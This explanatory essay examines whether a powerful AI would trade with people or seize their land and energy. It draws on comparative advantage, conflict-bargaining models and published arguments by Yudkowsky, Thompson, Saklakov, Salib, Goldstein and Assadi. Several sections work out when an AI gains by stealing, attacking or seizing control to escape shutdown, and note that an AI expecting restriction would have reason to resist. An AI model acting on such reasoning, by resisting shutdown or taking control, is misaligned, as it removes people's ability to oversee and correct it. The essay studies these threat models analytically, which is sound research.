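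Recent models differ over which workers would escape the ceiling on wages. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn exactly the price of AI while employers are switching to AI, but those whose work only complements AI earn more as output grows. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), pay for tasks with easily measured results falls toward the cost of computing, while pay for other tasks rises until somebody finds a way to measure their results too. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), some physical work might take so much computing power to automate that people would keep doing it for a long time.

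Most of these exceptions depend on AI being unable to do some work, or on the work costing too much to automate, so they offer little protection against an AI that is cheaper than people at everything. Rising wages would not show that the danger had passed. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek expects wages to rise until automation passes some threshold and then to collapse suddenly.

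*What Will Remain for People to Do* adds tasks that people prefer to have done by a person and tasks they believe require human moral judgment. A patient who insists on a human nurse gives that nurse a job however good the machines are. But the patient pays the nurse, so this doesn't give an AI a reason to trade with either of them. Salib and Goldstein speculate that an AI trained on human writing might itself acquire a taste for human work.

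### Why people do not trade with ants

A common objection to the idea that a powerful AI would trade with people is that people do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, concluded that ants have plenty of services they could sell, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or leaving a house when asked.

Grace estimated that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and guessed that it might work for $5. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could remove about 70 grams of crumbs a day, which she thought was more than falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. People cannot make this deal because they cannot tell the ants what they want or that they would pay for it. An AI could tell people both, so in her view the comparison with ants fails. She also acknowledges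 a less comforting difference, which is that ants can do many things people cannot, while AI may eventually do everything people can.

Critics of the essay argue that communication is only a small part of what makes such trade difficult. People can communicate with dogs, but they own and breed them instead of trading with them. An ant that understood simple instructions still could not be left to clean a building by itself. An employer has to explain the job, check the result, and guard against mistakes and sabotage. An AI that hired people would have to do the same, but it could avoid this work by designing a machine for the job, whereas people cannot yet build a robot ant.

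These costs can easily outweigh the savings from hiring. Say a GPU-hour costs 100, and servicing a rack costs 10 if a person does it and 101 if the AI does. If explaining the job and checking the work takes the AI one GPU-hour, the person's total cost rises to 110, and it is cheaper for the AI to do the job itself. The total is also 110 if the person instead wrecks equipment worth 10,000 on one visit in a hundred, an average loss of 100 per visit. Slowness may cost even more. If a person takes an hour longer than a robot and the rack's eight chips sit idle for that hour, the delay costs 800.

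Scarce chips therefore make human help more valuable and human delays more harmful. People would have the best chance of being hired for work that an AI can describe briefly, check easily and wait for without much loss, such as repairing spare equipment or surveying a site for a future factory. A person who had proved reliable would also be worth more than a stranger, because the AI could do less checking.

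### Selling property instead of labor

When energy is scarce enough to make human labor unprofitable, the energy people own becomes valuable. In the example, when a kilowatt-hour costs 100, the AI would pay at most 101 to have a rack serviced, but someone who owned the 10 kilowatt-hours needed for a person's upkeep could sell them for 1,000.

In Barnett's formula, landowners also receive a fixed share of output, so when output grows five-hundredfold and the amount of land stays the same, the rent on each acre grows five-hundredfold while the wage halves. Restrepo likewise finds that even if scarce land and energy pull wages down, the total income from labor and those resources would still rise. Whether people benefit then depends on how much of the land and energy they own.

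Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much richer even if wages collapse, because they would receive income from investments, property and government payments. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this being true. They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They admit that people who own almost nothing might starve but consider the risk small in rich democracies, which have spent a growing share of national income on welfare.

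Countries without large tax revenues or valuable resources would have less to share. In his emails with Newman, Noah Smith suggested that governments could take natural resources into public ownership and pay out the proceeds, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. He thought this would be easier than sharing ownership of AI.

Not all property would hold its value. A power station or a mine would be useful to almost any AI, but an office building is worth little if nobody commutes to it. Shares in a company would lose value if an AI could do the company's work for less. Owners would also have to keep enough land and energy for themselves, just when they would be most tempted to sell.

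Trade in property can also end sooner than trade in labor. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI would have reason to buy resources from people only until it owned the ones it could use better than they could. After that, trade would continue only if people's labor was still worth buying. Leasing a field would give its owner a longer-lasting income than selling it.

Labor is also harder to take by force than property. Grace observes that people could take almost none of the ants' services by force, because the ants have to cooperate. People could take the ants' food and soil without their cooperation. An AI that needs a technician's work has a reason to keep her alive and willing, but a solar farm produces the same electricity whether the AI bought it or took it.

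## Why gains from trade do not rule out gains from taking

The fifth premise of the case for trade is that trading yields more than taking. Ricardo's theorem cannot support this premise, because it compares trade only with self-sufficiency. In his example, Portugal needs 80 man-years of labor to buy a load of English cloth and 90 to make one. If sending soldiers to take the cloth required 30 man-years, counting wages, weapons and casualties, taking it would require less labor than buying or making it, and the theorem would still be true.

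A wider gap in ability makes the theorem even less relevant to the choice between trading and taking. If Portugal is ten times as productive, trade saves it only one man-year per load of cloth, while taking the cloth saves the nine man-years Portugal would need to make it, minus the soldiers' labor.

The stronger party may gain far more by taking the other's resources than by trading for its goods. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short online post, imagines a person who uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI can make a hamburger with 5 joules and a video with 20. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one. Seizing that energy is therefore worth a thousand times as much to the AI as the trade.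 If the AI lost only the trade when an attempt failed, it would do better to try whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. The post puts the threshold at one in fifty thousand, which seems to leave out the lost trade.

### Sunlight for Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was answering the claim that superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people at nearly every task, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for Earth would lose that fraction of the energy. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could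 easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to.

People could buy the sunlight instead only if they could use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of enjoyment from the cookie, he won't pay that much if he can get one for less elsewhere.

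He accepts Ricardo's theorem and works through an example with hotdogs and buns, but he objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labor goes on existing. After cars arrived, the work of horses was not always worth the hay they ate. Similarly, Native Americans' labor was not necessarily worth more than their land to Europeans.

One reply to the essay agrees that comparative advantage offers no protection in these cases, but attributes this to the failure of a different assumption, that the parties own themselves. A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses the deal on offer. In Ricardo's example, each country's outside option is to supply itself. Horses could not refuse to work for their owners, so they were never trading in Ricardo's sense. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still gain by having each country make what it had a comparative advantage in. He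 could use the theory to work out who should make the wine, but he would also decide how much of it the Portuguese could drink, and a Portuguese worker who refused might be killed.

Trade doesn't prevent one side from taking what the other owns. European settlers bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations while also taking their land. If people securely owned the sunlight that reaches Earth, they could go on living as they do now even if an AI wanted nothing they could make. Without secure ownership, being useful would protect them only as long as the AI needed their cooperation.

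Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the AI doesn't care about people, and that at least one AI will want all the sunlight it can get. He defends the second assumption by arguing that if a company's AI were content with one small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build a different AI.

### How much the parties spend on arms

Taking has drawbacks too, and economists have built models to study them. In *The Dark Side of the Force* (2001), Jack Hirshleifer wrote that people can make a living by producing and trading or by appropriating what others have produced. He counted lawsuits, strikes and takeover battles as conflict, along with war. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews the models that he and others developed.

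In the simplest case, two parties each have R units of resources and no court protects what they make. Party 1 spends G1 on arms and uses the rest to produce, and party 2 does the same with G2. Their joint output is 2R − G1 − G2, and each receives a share in proportion to its arms. Party 1 therefore gets:

V1 = [G1/(G1 + G2)] × (2R − G1 − G2) = 2R·G1/(G1 + G2) − G1

It should keep adding arms until one more unit raises the first term by exactly one unit, which happens when:

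2R·G2/(G1 + G2)² = 1

Because the parties are identical, both spend the same amount, G. The condition becomes R/(2G) = 1, so G = R/2. Each party spends half its resources on arms, and together they produce half of what they could have.

If each party starts with 100 units, each spends 50 on arms and ends up with 50 units of output. If neither armed, each would have 100. But neither can safely disarm alone, because if one spent only 10, the other would do best by spending about 35, which would bring it 121 units and leave the first with 34.

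If the parties are indifferent to risk and fighting itself destroys nothing, the same figures apply whether they fight and the winner takes all the output or they divide it peacefully in proportion to their chances of winning. In both cases, the loss comes from preparing to fight.

The loss is smaller if property is easier to defend than to seize. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim used a model that distinguishes offense from defense. If two equally armed parties each keep 90 percent of their own output and take 10 percent of the other's, each would spend about 17 of its 100 units on arms instead of 50.

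If property is hard to defend, self-sufficiency may become more attractive than trade. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a second product that each party can make alone and nobody can steal, but that is a poor substitute for what they could make together. In the simplest case, if a unit of resources yields more than half as much of the substitute as of the joint product, both parties choose self-sufficiency and neither arms. Fear of theft can therefore eliminate all their gains from trade even if nobody steals anything.

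### Why the less productive party may hold more power

Being richer doesn't necessarily make a party more powerful in this model. Suppose one party has 140 units of resources and the other has 60, and both are equally productive. Each still spends 50 on arms, so the richer one produces 90 and the poorer one 10, and they split the total equally, 50 each. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer party has more to gain by taking than by producing, so it spends a larger share of its resources on arms.

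Being more productive can make a party weaker. Suppose two parties each have 120 units of resources, but one makes four units of output from each unit and the other makes only one.

| | More productive party | Less productive party |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on arms | 50 | 100 |
| Output produced | 280 | 20 |
| Share of joint output | one-third | two-thirds |
| Output received | 100 | 200 |
| Output received if property were secure | 480 | 120 |

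The more productive party gives up four units of output for each unit it puts into arms, while the other party gives up only one. The less productive party therefore has a comparative advantage in fighting. It also does better than it would with secure property, so it has no reason to want courts. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, derived this inverse relation between productivity and power. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think it helps explain why, for much of history, kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who produced the food.

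This result assumes that both parties are equally good at turning resources into arms, so it offers limited reassurance about an AI, which would be more productive than people. Comparative advantage can lead a party to specialize in force, just as it led Portugal to specialize in wine. For example, an AI that was four times as productive as people and sixteen times as good at fighting would have the comparative advantage in fighting and would get the larger share.

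The model also assumes that both parties have enough resources to arm as much as they want. If the weaker party has already put everything it has into arms, it cannot respond when the other party adds more arms.

### Peace on terms that power sets

Arming doesn't have to lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen, since both sides could avoid the costs of fighting by agreeing beforehand on what a war would probably give them. In his example, two sides dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each side $20. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

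In general, let the disputed amount be 1, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of fighting to A and B. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share, x, falls in this range:

p − a < x < p + b

A range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting exists whenever fighting causes losses, however strong one side is. So an AI that could defeat people would not necessarily gain by attacking them, and might get nearly as much, or more, by threatening to attack.

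However, the peaceful split depends on p. Suppose that A spends $10 on arms and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war moves from $30–$70 to $50–$90. If they settle in the middle, A's share rises from $50 to $70, so it gains $20 for $10. If B then spends $10 to restore the balance, each gets $50 again but has $10 less. Even a trader who never intends to fight therefore has reason to gain power, because it can then negotiate a larger share.

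Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that how much the parties arm depends partly on how they divide the savings from peace. In their model, if war would destroy half of all output, parties that divide the output according to their chances of winning still put half of their resources into arms. If each instead gets what it could expect from war plus half of what peace saves, they put in only a third, because arms then have less effect on how the output is divided.

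In Fearon's model, losing the gains from trade is a cost of war. If fighting would end a trade worth $5 to A, A's cost of fighting rises by $5 and A will accept a smaller share of the disputed $100. But in the example where Portugal is ten times as productive as England, Portugal saves only 0.6 percent of its labor by trading, so the fear of losing that trade would do little to restrain it.

The limits of this protection are clearest when A is certain to win. Then p is 1, and B can get at most a, which is A's cost of fighting, including any trade A would lose. By Yudkowsky's figures, an AI that expected to lose more than one part in 2.2 billion of its income by blocking Earth's sunlight would do better to leave the hole in its shell. Such a small loss would be enough to deter it, which counts against the claim that such an AI would certainly take everything. But the AI might build the shell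 with little or no fighting. Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model only to AIs about as powerful as people, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power widens. He thinks the model applies no more to a vastly stronger AI than to a person stepping on an anthill.

Two sides of similar strength may still fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory in the $100 example, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing Japan's plan of attack would have ruined it. Goldstein expects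 such failures to be especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyze the same information differently.

### When one side is growing stronger

A commitment problem arises when a deal that benefits both sides fails because one side would later have reason to break it. An agreement to disarm can fail this way. Both sides then have to keep paying for arms, so each may prefer to eliminate the other and save the expense. In a two-period model, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that two sides that value the future as much as the present will choose war if it would destroy less than a fifth of what they are fighting over. Patience often makes cooperation easier, but in this model it makes war more attractive: the less the sides care about the future, the less destructive a war must be before they will choose it.

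The problem is worse when the balance of power is changing. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose two sides share $100 a year, and war would permanently reduce this to $80 a year, all of which would go to the winner. The rising side has a 30 percent chance of winning a war fought this year and an 80 percent chance of winning one fought in any later year. A dollar received a year from now is worth 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9), so a dollar every year forever, starting now, is worth $10 today.

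If they fight now, the declining side can expect 70 percent of $80, or $56 a year, which is worth $560 today. The rising side can expect $24 a year, worth $240. Both would do better with a permanent split of $65 a year for the declining side and $35 for the rising one, worth $650 and $350.

The rising side cannot be trusted to keep that bargain. From next year it could expect $64 a year from a war, so it would demand at least that much and leave the declining side no more than $36. Even if the rising side gave up the whole $100 this year, that plus $36 a year afterward would be worth only $424 to the declining side. The declining side therefore attacks now, which is worth $560 to it.

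Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the sides would save by not fighting. If they value the future almost as much as the present, this means:

D(1 − d) > d

D is the rise in one side's chance of winning, and d is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. In the example, D is 0.5 and d is 0.2, so the left side of the inequality is 0.4 and war follows. When the two sides are this patient, any sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points would be enough to cause war.

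A slower shift gives the sides time to make a deal. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning climbs from 30 to 80 percent in equal steps over five years. The rising side can let the declining side have the whole $100 in each of those five years and $36 a year afterward. That deal is worth about $622 today to the declining side, more than the $560 it would get from war. The rising side would never gain by breaking the deal early, because waiting until it is at full strength is worth more to it than fighting sooner.

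Fearon stresses that the declining side in these models fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise later. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

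If AI keeps improving, people will become weaker relative to it. An AI might sincerely prefer trade while it is weak, but it cannot bind a stronger successor, or its own later self, to the same terms. People who understood this would have reason to restrict or shut down the AI early, and an AI that expected them to would have reason to resist. Goldstein argues that this problem is especially likely because AI systems can gain new skills suddenly and may eventually improve themselves. The 2025 essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to countries, one of which might attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence first.

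A rising side can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to remove their motive for attacking. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities. In Powell's terms, a cap would help if it kept each increase smaller than the losses that peace avoids, but somebody would have to measure the increases accurately enough to notice when an AI had exceeded the cap.

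## Arguments that a powerful AI would still trade, and the replies

A cap on AI capabilities works only if somebody is strong enough to enforce it. Several writers argue that a selfish AI able to overpower people might still leave them much of what they own. If it robbed people, they might produce less for it later, and it might earn more from years of contracts than from one attack. It might also fear that other AIs would rob it next.

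### Stealing, taxing and trading

The economist Henry Thompson considers an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own. In the mildest of his four models, a government can take back stolen zinc and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished. It therefore trades, as long as punishing a theft costs people less than tolerating it. If a theft costs them $50 and punishing it would cost $80, they won't punish it, and an AI that knows this will steal.

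The other models assume an AI too strong to punish. In one, equally strong AIs control neighboring areas, and people can move part of their zinc production to a rival that steals less. The local AI may then skim, taking little enough that people stay. In another, people have nowhere to go, and Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a ruler who expects to stay in power has reason to tax his subjects rather than take everything, because his future revenue depends on what they keep producing.

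In both models, the same condition determines whether the AI holds back. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, T what it gets each year by taxing or skimming, s what it gets each year after a theft, and δ its discount factor.

Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now and s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if:

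T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

By stealing, the AI gains S − T this year but loses T − s in every later year, so it will hold back if it cares enough about those later years. Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is only 5, because people who have lost everything produce little. Then the AI will hold back only if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

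Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan. It might limit its own power to take, as some kings did to encourage investment. If people produce 100 under a 30 percent tax but would produce 140 under a 25 percent cap they trusted, the cap would raise the AI's revenue from 30 to 35. But people might not trust the cap, because nobody could hold the AI to it.

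These two models give an AI reason to keep people alive and productive, but the AI never trades in either of them, so they don't support the case for trade. Thompson assumes that the AI would gain less from buying zinc than from taxing people, and less even than from robbing people it has already ruined. The tax gives people nothing in return. He accepts that such an AI could equally be a slave-owner that provided food, health care and education only as far as they raised output.

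### If machines replace the people

The result depends heavily on s being small. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to keep people's work valuable to the AI, but an AI that seized the mines could run them with machines. If this brought it 40 a year after costs, δ would have to be at least 70/60, or about 1.17, so no discount factor below 1 would be high enough.

| Total value to the AI | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
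|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing people (T = 30) | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Stealing, if it still depends on people afterward (s = 5) | 105 | 145 | 595 |
| Stealing, if machines replace them (s = 40) | 140 | 460 | 4,060 |

When machines can replace people, a more patient AI gains more by stealing. The protection that patience gives people weakens gradually as the machines improve. If s is 25, δ must be at least 0.93 to prevent stealing, and once s reaches 30, no amount of patience is enough. An AI could also tax people only until the machines were ready.

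Machines also make it less useful for people to flee. People who leave can take their skills and some equipment, but not a mine or a field. If the AI can work the mine without them, it loses little when they leave.

Thompson's bleakest model gives the AI only one chance to steal, so it has no future taxes to protect. His solution comes from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in west central Africa in the late precolonial period. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance, and people deliver it later. It will do this if:

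β ≥ I/E

Here E is what the trade is worth to the AI, I is what it would get by ignoring people, and β is its discount factor for the time between payment and delivery. If the trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 40, β must be at least 0.8 for the AI to pay. If ignoring people is worth 60, the AI would never pay.

This is real trade, but it protects only people's future output, not land, existing power stations or ore that an AI could mine with machines.

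Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and that the AI is impatient. His formulas show that a patient AI would also take everything if people's resources were worth more to it without the people. He thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and he suggests that people could pay it to limit harms such as pollution. But an AI that needs no human labor may still want land and ore, and people would have no way to pay an AI that wanted nothing they had.

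### Patience and the off switch

Patience may also give an AI a reason to seize control in the first place. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of reward per period but faces a probability p, in each period, that people will shut it down for good. If it seizes control, it pays a cost C, forgoes one period's reward and is then safe forever. The two choices are worth:

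cooperating = 1/(1 − δ(1 − p))

seizing control = δ/(1 − δ) − C

With δ at 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward. Seizing control is worth 99 minus any losses from doing so, so the AI gains by seizing control unless those losses exceed about 49 periods' reward. If there are no losses, the AI gains at the same shutdown risk with any δ above about 0.91. An AI with a δ of 0.5 would not seize control even if the risk of shutdown were 50 percent per period.

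Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care little about the distant future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI would steal from people, whereas a patient one would tax them. Saklakov's model supports the original proposal. The two results are compatible because a patient AI has more reason to take control but, once in control, also has more reason to preserve the people it depends on.

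Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds and that the AI earns just as much afterward. The AI would earn less if people stopped working for it. In the example, however, it would have to lose about half its income before cooperating became the better choice, if seizing control had no other downside. A nearly self-sufficient AI would lose far less than that by ending trade.

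The risk of shutdown matters more. If people would never shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth 100 in the example, and the AI would gain nothing by seizing control. People might therefore protect themselves by promising not to use the off switch, if the AI could believe them.

### Contracts with an AI

Salib and Goldstein doubt that such a promise would be credible. Under current law an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it. A right not to be shut down would benefit the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. An agreement between people and the AI not to attack each other would fail too, because the loser of a successful attack might have no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, which corporations already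 have.

The argument starts from a game in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

Contracts that a court can enforce also let the two sides make many small deals, such as exchanging computing time for a vaccine. Each deal brings each side 3, and they can keep making deals unless one side attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

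This total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein remark that including it would generally just mean that trade needed more rounds to come out ahead. This holds only if the AI is extremely patient. With a discount factor δ of 0.9995 per round, trade overtakes the attack after 3,583 rounds. But an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the attack's value of 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the deals are worth at most 3,000, and the AI does better by attacking at once.

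The patience this requires depends on how often the two sides trade. With one deal a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 per deal is about 0.80 per year, which a patient AI could easily meet. With one deal a year, the AI would have to value next year's income at more than 99.94 percent of this year's.

The figures 3 and 5,000 are illustrations, so the ratio between the gains from trade and the gains from attacking matters more. If δ is 0.95 per year, trade is better only if a year of it brings in more than 5 percent of what an attack would bring in after costs. Suppose a nearly self-sufficient AI gains 0.2 percent of its income from trade. It would gain more by attacking if the attack brought in, after costs, more than 4 percent of one year's income.

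An attacker in the game also gains only once, whereas a captured power station would produce electricity every year. If the captured property yielded another 2 per round, trade would need 5,000 rounds to catch up, even without discounting. If it yielded 3 or more, trade would never catch up. The 5,000 could stand for all future income from the captured property, but then it would have to be larger for an AI that could use the property better.

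Even when trade is worth more than an attack, either side may attack out of fear. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. Suppose the choice is between attacking now and trading indefinitely, and trade is worth 6,000 in total. The AI should trade only if it thinks people are at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 5,100, it needs to be 91 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People would give up some of the profit from the AIs' work, which would be evidence that they meant to cooperate.

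An AI could use its earnings to prepare for a later attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is almost certain without the rights, so at worst the rights postpone it. They concede that people might have had some chance against the original AI but would have none against a much stronger one. Their reply also depends on the payoffs they chose. If people and AIs would probably stay at peace anyway, granting the rights could increase the danger.

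To reduce this danger, they would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules, but only if it owned something. People could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, since that would hurt AIs much more than people. These measures work only if people can still detect and punish violations, as in Thompson's mildest model.

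### The fear of being next

The contract argument fails if people have nothing left to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi also wants AIs to own property and earn wages, but he doesn't assume that they need human labor. People could live entirely on rent and investments. He argues that AIs would still respect human property because each AI would fear losing its own if taking property became normal. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

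His main example is Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Seizing the property would bring them only about $3,000 for each of their residents. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because a seizure would make everyone wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, leaving less for anyone to buy.

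He also cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, requisitioned farm products and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures cannot explain the whole collapse.

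The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that any other state could easily imagine itself in Alaska's place, while AIs that did all the useful work would have little in common with people who did none. He said the AIs could protect the property of every owner who worked and take everyone else's. Assadi replied that working AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete too, so an AI with savings would not want a rule that let others rob it once it stopped being useful.

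Filan then asked about the strongest AIs, which might never become obsolete. Assadi thought the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher pay if they saw people lose everything. Filan answered that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi said the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. He added that small models might remain the cheapest way to do simple jobs, in which case the winners would have to rebuild those models. Both thought the outcome would depend partly on how hard computers were to destroy, which neither could predict.

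Filan also worried that one theft could set off others. Suppose 200 AIs each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of starting to take property. The chance that at least one would do so is 63 percent. Assadi conceded that a chain reaction was possible but thought AIs might police one another to prevent it.

### A dominant AI or a perfectly coordinated group

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI can meet all its own needs, since no other AI could rob it later. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, because he thinks progress also depends on more chips and data. In the AXRP interview, he gives the same range for the risk of human extinction or enslavement if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He did not derive these personal estimates from a model.

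The argument also fails if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights to deal with one another. Assadi doubts they will coordinate that well. AIs could still hide information or break promises, and inspecting a neural network doesn't reliably reveal what it will do. Two AIs might build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them could secretly give it a flaw. These obstacles would be smaller for copies of one AI with the same goal.

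AIs that coordinated only somewhat better than people might still exclude them, much as people don't trade with ants. Assadi replies that Amazon has far more advanced legal and software systems than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stock. However, a government stronger than Amazon protects the seller. Filan suggests pigs as a closer comparison. If people feared that AIs would follow their example, they would have reason to stop killing pigs, but most people still eat pork. Assadi answers that animals don't respect a rule against killing either, and that few people have considered what example they are setting for AIs.

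### Tasmania and the Cherokee

Tasmania is Assadi's clearest example of a conquest in which the conquerors may have gained by taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, though researchers dispute which ones. Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and moved survivors to a smaller island, where most died. Assadi attributes the outcome to the huge gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. He infers that people would be in more danger if they suddenly met a separate society of powerful AIs than if AIs developed gradually within human companies and courts.

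He argues that most conquerors took less. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. This is Olson's reasoning, and it would have failed if pasture had been worth more than taxes.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had treaties with the United States. They had also adopted American farming methods and a similar system of government, yet the United States took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and a failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He considers the removal a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises, which worsened later wars. But white Americans did not conclude that the government would take their own farms next.

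Assadi is mainly arguing against total expropriation. In the AXRP interview, he describes Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan to press tribes into giving up most of their land in exchange for plows and training in modern farming. He considers that plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. An AI that feared setting a bad example might still force people into similar sales.

### Secure property for some

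American slavery is stronger evidence against the idea that taking from one group endangers everyone's property. White owners had secure property and working courts for generations while the law treated enslaved Black people as property. The racial line was clear enough that white planters did not fear becoming slaves. AIs might draw an equally clear line between themselves and people. They could agree to take people's savings but not those of obsolete AIs, and then no AI would have to worry about losing its own.

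Assadi questions why the world would divide between AIs and humans. Most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and AIs with different goals might form alliances that include people. He thinks such a division is more likely if AIs have no rights, since they would then share a grievance. Slave revolts have often ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. But AIs would want people as allies only if people had something to contribute. If human labor were worthless, people could offer little except their property, which an AI might be able to take without an alliance.

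## Experiments where people and AI agents can produce, trade or steal

The arguments for and against trade all predict how selfish parties would behave if they could produce, trade or steal. Economists have given people these choices in laboratories and paid them according to how well they did. Some of these experiments also test whether people discover the gains from trade on their own, as Ricardo's theorem assumes.

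### Discovering trade in a virtual village

In *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process* (2006; later version in *The Economic Journal*, 2009), Crockett, Smith and Wilson gave each student a field and a house on a computer screen. A session had 40 periods, and every seventh was a rest. In the other periods, each field produced red and blue items for ten seconds, in a mix the student chose. The students then had 90 seconds to drag items into houses and could write to one another in a chat room, but nobody told them that they could put items in someone else's house. They earned money for the combinations of items in their own houses. One type of student needed three reds for every blue, and the other needed one red for every two blues.

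Without trade, the first type could earn 30 cents per period and the second 26. If the first made only red items and the second only blue, they would have 130 reds and 110 blues. They could then earn 90 and 80 cents by swapping 40 reds for 30 blues. But a student who specialized and found no partner earned nothing.

Working full-time, the first type could make 130 reds or about 23 blues, and the second about 25 reds or 110 blues. Each type was better at making one good, so the experiment doesn't test Ricardo's harder case, in which one side, Portugal, is better at making both.

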